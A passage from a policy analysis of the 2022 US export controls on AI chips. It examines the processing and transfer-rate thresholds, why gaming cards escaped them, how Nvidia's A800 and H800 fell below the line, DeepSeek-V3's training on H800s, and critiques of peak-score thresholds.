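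The table also shows that BIS could have set either threshold much lower without catching any more of the Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips on sale in October 2022. The highest processing score below the line was the MI100's 2,954, and the lowest above it was the A100's 4,992, so a threshold of 3,000 would have caught the same chips. The gap in transfer rates ran from the MI210's 364 GB/s to the 664 GB/s of the A100 and Gaudi2, so a limit of 400 GB/s would also have made no difference.

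Limits of 3,000 and 400 would have restricted the same American accelerators on the day the rule took effect, so a desire to spare existing sales cannot fully explain why BIS put the thresholds so close to the A100. Manufacturers would also have had to remove far more performance to get a chip below either of these lower limits. For example, the 21-port Gaudi2 and the A800, with its 400 GB/s of NVLink, would still have needed a license.

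## Why gaming graphics cards stayed outside the rule

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a processing score of about 5,285, higher than the A100's. According to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Top 5 Remarks From GTC 2022* (2022), Nvidia set its release for October 12, five days after BIS published the rule. An ordinary buyer in China could still get the card without a license because it exchanges data with other chips at only about a tenth of the 600 GB/s threshold in 3A090.

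### The scores of gaming cards

Gaming cards have tensor cores because games now use neural networks. Nvidia's DLSS software draws each image at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the detail. On the RTX 4090, it also generates entire frames. The same cores can multiply matrices for any other purpose.

The table below applies the 2022 test to four gaming cards, using the dense speeds in NVIDIA's technical papers on the two chip families.

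| Card | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Score (calculated) | Transfer rate in GB/s (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 119 | 1,904 | 64 (PCIe only) |
| RTX 3090 | 142 | 2,272 | 112.5 + 64 = 176.5 |
| RTX 4080 | 194.9 | 3,118 | 64 (PCIe only) |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 64 (PCIe only) |
| A100, for comparison | 312 | 4,992 | 664 |

The RTX 3090 failed both conditions. It had NVLink, but with only four narrow links, which together carry 56.25 GB/s in each direction and connect at most two cards. The RTX 4090 failed only the transfer condition. Graphics cards also send data to monitors, but a single display cable carries at most about 6 GB/s, so counting those outputs would not change the results.

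BIS did not exempt consumer products in 2022, and 3A090 applied the same criteria to chips designed or sold for games as to other chips. Without the transfer-rate condition, the RTX 4090 would have needed a license for export to China.

The other three cards fell below the processing threshold if the exporter used the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The literal definition uses the longest input or output instead. Under that definition, even the RTX 3080 exceeds the threshold, with a score of more than 7,600, because it performs 238 trillion 8-bit operations per second and keeps the totals in 32 bits. Sellers of gaming cards did not have to settle which bit length was correct, because the transfer condition kept all the cards outside the rule.

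### Why the RTX 4090 has no NVLink

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company removed NVLink from the RTX 4090 to use the space on the chip for AI processing, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*. He also said that the new generation of PCIe would be fast enough to connect several cards. But Nvidia's specifications list the RTX 4090 with the older fourth generation, at 64 GB/s. The fifth generation would have doubled that to 128 GB/s, still far below the threshold.

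Keeping NVLink would not have brought the card under the rule either. With the same links as the RTX 3090, its total transfer rate would have been 176.5 GB/s. Nvidia would have needed almost five times as much NVLink capacity to reach the 600 GB/s threshold.

Nvidia's decision to leave NVLink out of the RTX 4090 settled one possible dispute, since a link that buyers could switch back on would have counted toward the card's transfer rate under the rule. An enthusiast who took apart one manufacturer's RTX 4090 found a place for NVLink contacts on the circuit board, but no copper there. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* notes that Nvidia had officially said the card's AD102 chip did not support NVLink, in which case buyers had no link to switch on.

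### Whether officials intended to spare gaming cards

Kendler's briefing on the rule does not mention gaming or consumer cards. She said BIS wanted the least possible effect on commerce, which is consistent with intending to spare these cards but equally consistent with many other choices.

The timing suggests that BIS did not add the transfer condition to exempt the RTX 4090. The government was already using both measures in its August 26, 2022 letter to Nvidia, and Nvidia did not announce the card until September. Nvidia's fastest gaming card in August was the RTX 3090 Ti, with a score of 2,560, so a processing threshold of 4800 alone would have left all of its gaming cards then on the market well outside the rule. Nvidia may have told officials about the new card in advance, but there is no public evidence that it did.

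Official policy became much clearer in October 2023, when BIS dropped the transfer condition and exempted chips that score below 4800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers (Arnold & Porter, *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Export Compliance Daily reported that the administration did not consider certain consumer chips, including those for gaming, a national security risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the government had not sought to control consumer gaming chips and used the exemption to avoid doing so while lowering the processing threshold.

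These sources describe the policy in 2023, and officials may not have fully considered the question a year earlier. But the sources show that BIS needed another way to separate gaming cards from data-center chips once it dropped the transfer condition. The RTX 4090 scored too high for the new exemption and came under a lighter license requirement. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

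### How the RTX 4090 compares with an A100 for training

The RTX 4090 scores 6 percent higher than the A100 but is a much weaker chip for training large models. The table compares it with the 80-gigabyte server version of the A100.

| | RTX 4090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 5,285 | 4,992 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, with 32-bit totals | 165 | 312 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 80 |
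| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 2,039 |
| Transfer rate (GB/s) | 64 | 664 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 450 | 400 |

The second row accounts for much of the difference. The RTX 4090 reaches 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second only when it keeps the running totals in 16 bits. It runs at half that speed with the 32-bit totals that developers normally use for training. The A100 runs at 312 trillion with either size of total. For ordinary training, the gaming card therefore has a little more than half the A100's peak speed and uses about twice as much electricity per operation.

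Memory is an even tighter limit. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and the method's running records. At that rate, 24 GB holds about 1.5 billion parameters and 80 GB holds about 5 billion, with no room left for intermediate results. Anyone training a larger model has to divide it among several cards or move part of the data to the computer's slower main memory.

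The RTX 4090's slow links matter when a model is divided among chips. In the earlier example, eight chips share a 10-billion-parameter model by splitting its matrix multiplications. If both types of chip run at half their peak speed, eight A100s need about 0.2 seconds for the arithmetic in each step and 0.03 seconds to exchange results. Eight RTX 4090s would need about 0.37 seconds for the arithmetic and at least 0.29 seconds for the exchange, so the whole step would take almost three times as long even though the RTX 4090 has the higher score.

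In practice the exchange would probably take even longer. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper critical of the export controls, explains that Nvidia restricts GPUDirect RDMA to its data-center GPUs. This feature lets one GPU read another's memory directly. Without it, data has to pass through the computer's main memory, which adds delay.

This restriction is in Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the card, not in the hardware. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp released a modified driver that allows RTX 4090s in the same computer to exchange data directly. That removes the detour but does not make PCIe faster.

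Splitting the work by layers or by training data reduces the traffic between cards. This makes training on gaming cards feasible, though it becomes less efficient as the model and the number of cards grow.

Another obstacle is the license for Nvidia's gaming-card driver, which has prohibited use in data centers since late 2017, except for blockchain processing. This is a private contract that Nvidia has to enforce, and it did not affect whether an exporter needed an export license from BIS. It may have discouraged large cloud companies that depended on Nvidia for other products, but it would have been much harder to enforce against a small company with a room full of computers.

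### What gaming cards do well

The main attraction of these cards is their price. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 at $1,599, while an A100 commonly cost around $10,000. Six RTX 4090s therefore cost about as much as one A100, and together have about three times its peak speed for ordinary training and 144 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. But the buyer also has to pay for more computers to hold six cards, and for up to 2,700 watts of power instead of 400.

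The RTX 3090's memory alone made it attractive. The card cost $1,499 at launch, according to Guru3D's *GPU Architecture*, and had the same 24 GB of memory as the later card. Gupta and colleagues note that many academic labs try to get the most memory for their money rather than the most processing cores. NVIDIA marketed the RTX 3090 partly for AI work, describing it as a card for "creators, data scientists, AI developers, and extreme gamers".

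Either card can run a trained model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the memory to 8 GB. Gupta and colleagues report that doing this to one such model, Meta's Llama 3, changed a standard measure of its predictions by only about 0.02 percent.

Speed in this kind of work often depends on memory bandwidth, because to generate text for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's parameters for each new token. With a 16 GB model, the RTX 4090 can generate at most 63 tokens per second, and the A100 about 127. The gaming card is half as fast for less than a fifth of the price, and it doesn't need to exchange data with other GPUs.

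Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, can also fit on one card. Developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, so they need to store gradients and running records only for the additions. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up about 16 GB, which leaves about 8 GB of a 24 GB card for everything else.

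The RTX 4090, a gaming card, uses the same AD102 chip as the L40, a data-center card that NVIDIA recommends for "single-GPU AI training and development". The L40 has twice as much memory but is only about 10 percent faster in 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation, which suggests that a gaming card can do much of the same work on smaller models.

### Evidence of use in China

Little public evidence shows how much Chinese developers used gaming cards for AI in 2022 and 2023. Gupta and colleagues cite reporting that RTX 3090s and 4090s were in use for AI in China, and refer to "bootleg data centers" built from them, but don't say how many cards were involved or which models developers trained on them. Sales figures would not show how many cards were used for AI, because most buyers of gaming cards presumably use them for games.

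An analysis of the published training code for Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024, suggests that gaming cards were not good enough for Tencent's largest model. The code uses a 16-bit number format that the RTX 3090 and 4090 both support, so the format alone did not rule them out. But the code also turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which Nvidia does not allow on gaming cards, between servers with eight GPUs each. Tencent said it used the H20, a data-center chip that complied with the export rules at the time. For two smaller image and video models, Tencent researchers reported using A100s and H100s.

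This evidence comes from one company, and its code dates from after the 2022 test had ceased to be in force. Still, Tencent could have bought RTX 4090s freely until October 2023, and it used data-center chips for work that needed many GPUs. This is consistent with CSET's account of the 2023 exemption, according to which BIS wanted to avoid controlling chips that are hard to use in data centers for training large AI systems.

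The transfer condition made a reasonable distinction for large training runs, where the RTX 4090's score greatly overstates its value. It worked less well for some other uses that BIS cited in the rule. For example, facial recognition software can run on a single gaming card, and a surveillance agency could cover more cameras by adding cards without connecting them to each other.

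## How Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall below the line

The US government restricted the A100 by letter on August 26, 2022, and within about two months Nvidia had started making a version it could sell in China without a license. Nvidia had good reason to move quickly, since mainland China had brought in 26 percent of its revenue in the 2022 financial year, according to TechNode. A month after the letter, the Chinese outlet Caixin reported that Nvidia was considering alternatives that would "fulfill most of the needs in China". Nvidia confirmed the new chip, the A800, on November 7, after Reuters noticed Chinese server makers advertising it. According to Lee's *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, a spokesperson said the A800 went into production in the third quarter, which for Nvidia ended in October.

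The A800 differs from the A100 only in the speed of its NVLink connections, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*. Nvidia reduced that speed from 600 to 400 GB/s. The chip kept the A100's arithmetic speed and its processing score of 4,992, but it needed no license because its transfer rate was below the threshold.

The new NVLink speed is the capacity of eight of the A100's twelve NVLink connections, and PCIe brings the total to 464 GB/s. Nvidia could have kept ten connections and still stayed below the 600 GB/s limit. It may have left a larger margin because it planned the chip before BIS published the exact limits. As Nvidia described it, the August letter set the thresholds roughly at the A100's level, and a chip with ten connections, which would have had 85 percent of the A100's transfer rate, might have been too similar.

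### How Nvidia slowed finished chips

Many large chips have small manufacturing defects, and Nvidia designs its chips so that it can still sell the defective ones. For example, the full A100 design has 128 processor blocks, but Nvidia promises customers only 108. Nvidia can permanently disconnect a faulty block by blowing a tiny fuse on the chip.

CSIS, citing industry sources, reports that Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses on the chips, which reduced their link speed but not their processing speed. Nvidia therefore did not need the years that US officials had expected it to spend developing a special chip for China.

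The fuses also kept the A800 from counting as a chip that buyers could program back to full speed, because software cannot repair a blown fuse. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes Nvidia as saying that the hardware "ensures that it always meets" the government's test.

### The H800

In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, a version of the H100 for China. CSIS reports that making it required some minor re-engineering beyond blowing fuses.

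Nvidia declined to explain exactly how the H800 differed from the H100, and early accounts of the H800's link speed were wrong. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia had cut the speed by about half, to around 300 GB/s, but later documents give 400 GB/s. The lower figure may come from halving the 600 GB/s that Nvidia lists for the H100's PCIe card, instead of the 900 GB/s it lists for the server version.

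The table compares the server versions of the four chips. The H800's score is based on the assumption that its tensor cores are as fast as the H100's at 16 bits.

| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | Distance from 600 | Processing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 64 above | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 136 below | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 428 above | 15,830 |
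| H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | 72 below | 15,830 |

The H800 came closer to the limit than the A800 because its PCIe connection is twice as fast. One more NVLink connection would have raised its total link speed to 578 GB/s, and two more would have raised it over the limit, to 628 GB/s. Nvidia kept almost all the link speed that the rule allowed, on a chip whose processing score was more than three times the threshold.

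Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "regulatory compliance", but 3A090 did not require it. An unmodified H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,288 in that format, below the threshold. Exporters also had to use a chip's highest score from any format, so the 64-bit score would not have counted if another format scored higher.

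Nvidia more likely slowed the 64-bit units because of the separate control on supercomputers. About 1,500 H100s housed close together would reach that control's 64-bit limit. The slower units let customers build larger clusters before reaching it and made little difference to AI developers.

### What the slower links cost inside a server

A job that fits on one GPU should run as fast on an A800 as on an A100. The A800's slower links reduce performance when GPUs in the same server have to wait for each other's data.

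In the earlier example, eight GPUs share one copy of a 10-billion-parameter model by splitting its matrix multiplications. The table below extends the example to all four chips. It assumes that each chip runs at half its peak 16-bit speed and cannot calculate while it exchanges data.

| Chip | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Exchange (milliseconds) | Whole step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 197 | 31 | 228 |
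| A800 | 197 | 47 | 244 |
| H100 | 62 | 21 | 83 |
| H800 | 62 | 47 | 109 |

The H800 takes 31 percent longer than the H100, a much larger slowdown than the A800's 7 percent. This is because Nvidia cut the H800's link bandwidth by more than half, and because the chip computes so fast that exchanging data takes up a larger share of each step. At worst, on a job that only sent data over NVLink, the A800 would take 1.5 times as long as the A100, and the H800 would take 2.25 times as long as the H100.

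But the H800 still finishes the step in less than half the time an unrestricted A100 needs. BIS had apparently set its limits to keep the A100 out of China, yet five months later Nvidia was offering Chinese companies the H800.

Industry estimates from the time are similar to these calculations. The Financial Express' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), a Reuters report from May, cites experts who expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks. Asia Financial, which carried the same report, adds that some costs could double compared with Nvidia's fastest US chips. Naveen Rao, whose startup MosaicML helped customers run AI models on limited hardware, also estimated a slowdown of 10 to 30 percent. These were forecasts, since Nvidia was not yet shipping the H800 in high volumes.

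*NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100*, by AleksandarK, reports a much larger performance loss, of 30 percent. The A800's slower links could explain that loss only if the A100 spent more than four-fifths of its time on NVLink traffic. That would be very unusual for training, so the figure is a poor guide to what most A800 buyers lost.

Tencent estimated in April 2023 that H800 systems would cut the training time for its largest AI model from 11 days to 4, according to Asia Financial. The comparison was with Tencent's existing systems, so it shows the gain from newer chips but not the loss from the H800's slower links.

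### How DeepSeek trained a large model on H800s

The most detailed public account of a large training run on these chips comes from DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

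DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, but each token passes through only eight of them, plus one more that processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

This design requires less arithmetic but more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to its experts and back. Without countermeasures, this exchange would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

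Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across GPUs during training because this was inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. It placed successive layers on different GPUs instead. It also developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds data through the layers from both ends at once. Each GPU calculates for one batch while exchanging data for another, so most of the exchange adds no time to training.

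DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between its servers. NVLink connects only the eight GPUs inside each server, where it carries 200 GB/s in each direction. Between servers, each GPU depends on a network card that carries 50 GB/s. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, its data would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then forwards it to the right GPUs. DeepSeek sent the data to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved the volume compared with 16 bits.

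DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, or 15 percent, to this communication, which left the tensor cores in those blocks idle.

Only some of these choices follow from the export rule, which led Nvidia to slow NVLink but not the network cards. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek used eight 400-gigabit network cards per server to compensate for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server also has eight cards of that speed. A company training the same model on H100s would have faced the same bottleneck between servers, and could have used the same scheduling and the same limit of four servers per token. The decision not to split matrix multiplications is the one most clearly connected to the H800's slower links.

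### How efficient the run was

Zhao and colleagues measured DeepSeek's training speed at 39 or 44 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, depending on how they counted the operations in one part of the model. These percentages overstate how much of the chips' capacity DeepSeek used, because it did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, and the H800's peak speed is twice as high in that format.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the run with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta that performs about as well as DeepSeek's or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used on H800s. Meta also used about eight times as many GPUs, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

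Most of the difference comes from the design of the models. Zhao and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, while Meta's model takes 2,448 billion because it uses all its parameters for every token. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek therefore performed roughly as many useful operations per hour on an H800 as Meta did on an H100.

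The slower links may still have slowed DeepSeek's training despite that result. Meta trained in 16 bits, while DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which could have made up for a substantial loss from slower communication. A fair test would train the same model with the same software on both chips.

### What the DeepSeek case proves

If DeepSeek's account is accurate, a Chinese company could train a very capable model on about 2,000 chips that complied with the 2022 rule. CSIS rates DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024.

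DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens in the main training stage would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The technical report gives 2.664 million for that stage. But both documents come from DeepSeek, so the match does not rule out deliberate misreporting.

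DeepSeek would have had a reason to misreport which chips it used. CSIS points out that Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would be admitting to illegal activity if it said it had used any. The industry analyst Ben Thompson considers the model's design good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because so many of its features suit chips with slow links. CSIS agrees, but the evidence is a little weaker than it seems, since most of those features would also have helped on H100s.

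DeepSeek may also have had many other chips. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. These included at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a chip Nvidia later designed for China. High-Flyer had reportedly bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls.

DeepSeek could have used any of these chips for experiments before the final run. It says the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. (CSIS writes that the figure also excludes post-training, but it includes 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage.) A company with only 2,048 H800s might never have arrived at the same design.

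### A cost that grows with the size of the cluster

Nvidia argued that its chips for China would fall further behind over time. It told Reuters that the rule required products with "an expanding gap between the two markets", Asia Financial reports. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the gap would "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every 6 to 12 months. Nvidia had an interest in making these chips sound harmless because it wanted to keep selling them, but its argument has a sound technical basis.

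Suppose many servers, each with eight GPUs, train copies of the 10-billion-parameter model and average their gradients after each step. The GPUs in each server first combine their gradients over NVLink. Each GPU then averages one-eighth of the result over the network with its counterparts in other servers. Finally, the GPUs in each server share the averaged eighths over NVLink.

Each GPU sends 35 GB over NVLink and about 5 GB over the network. This takes 0.18 seconds on H100s and 0.28 seconds on H800s. For the transfer to finish during the backward pass, a GPU running at half its peak 16-bit speed must process about 2,200 tokens per step if it is an H100, or about 3,400 if it is an H800.

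If developers process 16 million tokens per step, they can use up to about 4,700 H800s or 7,300 H100s before the chips have to wait for this exchange. The H800's slower links therefore cause no delay in the exchange until a cluster exceeds about 4,700 chips.

According to CSIS, the US company xAI was operating a cluster of 200,000 H100s by early 2025, almost 100 times as many GPUs as DeepSeek's cluster had. DeepSeek's network design could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. Rao told Reuters that developers could work around the slower links with better algorithms for perhaps ten years. Because DeepSeek's cluster was relatively small, its run supports that claim only at moderate scale.

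A fixed limit on link speed also becomes more restrictive as unrestricted hardware improves. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction, or 1,800 GB/s in total, which is three times the 2022 threshold. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system like DeepSeek's, in which the GPUs exchange data over 50 GB/s network cards, could run DeepSeek-V3 at 67 tokens per second per user at most. With the NVL72's links, the theoretical maximum would be about 1,200.

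Others expected the limit to matter less. Cade Daniel, an engineer at the startup Anyscale, told Reuters the limit would have had much more impact if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger. An anonymous industry source said a company might have to spend $20 million on a training run instead of $10 million, but that this would not stop Alibaba or Baidu. The 2022 rule limited the speed of each chip's links but not the number of chips, so a rich company could make up for at least part of the slowdown by buying more chips.

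### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between October 31, 2022 and October 31, 2023, according to CSIS. The share from the A800 and H800 is unclear because the total includes chips that few customers used for AI. Nvidia had first thought $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk, or $1.6 billion a year. Sales of the two chips may have been much higher than that, because demand for AI chips rose sharply after ChatGPT came out.

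Orders are also a poor guide to how many chips reached China. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nvidia confirmed in March 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. But *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China* (Li, 2023) reported in October that Tencent and ByteDance had ordered large quantities of H800s but had received none. The two accounts of Tencent are hard to reconcile, unless the company had early access to a small number of chips or used them through someone else.

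Smuggling patterns suggest indirectly that buyers saw the A800 and H800 as close substitutes for the original chips. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China while the two were available, because they performed so similarly to the originals. By early 2024, after Nvidia had lost permission to sell them freely, industry sources described large operations smuggling H100s.

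According to CSIS, officials recognized the problem about a month after the A800 became public, in December 2022. Nvidia announced the H800 three months after that, and both chips remained legal to sell without a license until BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that Nvidia then told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong.

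## Whether a chip's peak score measures the ability to train AI

The A800 and H800 kept their full processing speed for AI, so Nvidia's success with them exposed a fault in the transfer condition, not in the processing score. Critics object to the score itself because buyers can combine weaker chips, real programs never reach a chip's peak speed, the formula leaves out memory, and a fixed number goes out of date as chips improve.

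### Combining weaker chips

The 2022 entry limited the performance of each chip but not the number of chips a customer could buy. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rest on the assumption that governments can stop restricted buyers from combining lower-performance chips, but provide no way to do so.

Eight V100s, which needed no license, have about the same total processing score as one H100:

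| | Eight V100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 16,000 | 15,830 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 2,400 | 700 |
| Memory (GB) | 256 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,200 | 3,350 |
| NVLink rate of each chip (GB/s) | 300 | 900 |
| Space in eight-GPU servers | A whole server | One-eighth of a server |

The extra electricity is affordable. Replacing 1,000 H100s with 8,000 V100s adds 1.7 megawatts of power demand, which costs about $1.5 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The V100s also need eight times as many servers, and if the two chips are equally reliable, there will be about eight times as many chip failures.

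Communication is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, where servers train copies of a 10-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens per step, up to about 7,300 H100s can average their gradients without delaying the work. Nvidia's DGX-1 server has eight V100s and four 100-gigabit network cards, so each GPU gets 6.25 GB/s in each direction, an eighth of what each H100 has. Exchanging gradients would take each V100 about a second, and the cluster would start to lose time at about 9,900 chips, which together have the arithmetic speed of only about 1,250 H100s. Faster network cards would raise that limit.

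The V100 also lacks BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide numerical range that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, as Gupta and colleagues note. In the older 16-bit format, very small gradients can round to zero, so developers have to scale the numbers up before the backward pass and down again afterward. This is inconvenient, but developers know how to do it, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-3 on a V100 cluster.

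CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could already match the 100,000-GPU clusters of leading US companies by combining smuggled chips, chips modified for China and domestic chips. It expects this approach to fail once a single model requires millions of chips. It estimates that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States, but considers these totals less important than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips in one place.

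### The separate limit on supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled combined chips through a separate license requirement for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. A machine counted as a supercomputer if it reached 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS applied the requirement to parts for designing, operating, maintaining or repairing the machine, and allowed no license exceptions. It expected the section containing this control to generate five additional license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the advanced computing entries.

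The number of A100s that make a supercomputer depends on which of the chip's arithmetic units count. The volumes below follow a layout from *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper from the US think tank Institute for Progress. The layout has eight chips per server, four servers per rack, and two rows of seven-foot racks with aisles.

| Limit | Units counted | Trillion operations per second per A100 | A100s needed | Volume (cubic feet) |
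|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits | Tensor cores | 19.5 | 5,130 | 28,600 |
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits | Ordinary units | 9.7 | 10,310 | 57,000 |
| 200 petaflops at 32 bits | Tensor cores (TF32) | 156 | 1,280 | 7,300 |
| 200 petaflops at 32 bits | Ordinary units | 19.5 | 10,260 | 57,000 |

The definition of a supercomputer uses the term "single-precision (32-bit)" and does not mention TF32. If TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic, about 1,280 A100s are enough to qualify, and they fit easily within the 41,600 cubic feet allowed. If only the ordinary units count, an A100 cluster with this layout cannot qualify, because that volume holds only about 7,500 of the chips.

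IFP counts TF32 performance, which gives DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. It therefore concludes that the cluster probably qualified as a supercomputer. If only the ordinary 32-bit units are counted, the cluster had about 137 petaflops, which is below the limit.

The control also had practical weaknesses. It depended on what the seller knew at the time of export, but buyers can combine chips after delivery. The volume limit makes it a test of density, so a company could avoid it by spreading the same racks over a larger hall. IFP points out that the definition does not specify whether cooling equipment counts toward the volume.

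Still, the government could use the control against chips well below the 4800 threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, scores only 2368. According to an editor's note that IFP later added to its paper, Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the US government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions.

### How much of the peak speed developers get

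Engineers compare a chip's achieved speed with its peak speed by calculating its utilization:

utilization = useful operations ÷ (chips × time × peak speed)

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 39 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is the lower of the two figures DeepSeek reported. The same calculation gives about 33 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 15 trillion training tokens.

Chips lose the rest of their capacity while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or while engineers restart a run after a failure. The peak is also somewhat unrealistic because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, a GPU can sustain its boost clock only for a limited time before it overheats and slows down.

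The score can still be useful for an export rule when utilization is low. If every chip reached about a third of its peak, the score would still rank them correctly. The ranking can fail when utilization differs between chips, for example because one manufacturer has better software. McGuire reports in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the processing score of Nvidia's H200 but, according to DeepSeek, only 60 percent of its performance. Huawei's chip therefore delivers about a quarter less performance per point of score than Nvidia's. This error is small compared with the H100's score, which was 3.3 times the threshold.

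### The argument of *Whack-a-Chip*

In November 2024, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software can defeat any export control based on hardware thresholds. Their main evidence is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which matched leading open models on several tests even though Tencent said it had used H20s.

They attribute this to several techniques. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek-V3. Tencent trained it in the 16-bit format BF16, which can be up to 2.5 times as fast as training in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100. Tencent also used DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library that divides the parameters, gradients and the optimizer's running records among many GPUs, so that no single chip has to store them all.

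The processing score already includes some of these gains. Gupta and colleagues point out that an A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The chip scores 4,992 in both cases if the TF32 format counts as 32 bits, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers is using capacity that BIS has already counted.

Mixture-of-experts models are a stronger example because they reduce the number of operations that training requires, which no measure of hardware can reflect. Every such gain in efficiency makes a fixed threshold less effective if officials wanted to keep China from reaching a particular military or surveillance capability. But American companies can use the same method on better chips. If officials wanted to preserve a lead, a method that helps both sides equally leaves the relative gap in computing power unchanged.

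The evidence about Tencent is also less certain than the paper suggests. The published code narrows the hardware to Nvidia data-center GPUs from the A100's generation or later, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show which generation. The case for the H20 therefore depends on Tencent's own statement, and IFP notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. But in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which matters most for training, the H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, only 15 percent of the H100's 989 trillion.

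If Tencent did train the whole model on H20s, it may have succeeded by using a lot of them. IFP estimates that the training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months. The four-month figure assumes 90 percent utilization, more than twice what DeepSeek achieved, so a cluster of that size would probably have needed closer to nine. IFP infers that Tencent had a larger cluster that violated the supercomputer rule. IFP uses this case, which Gupta and colleagues also cite, to argue for stricter controls and better enforcement.

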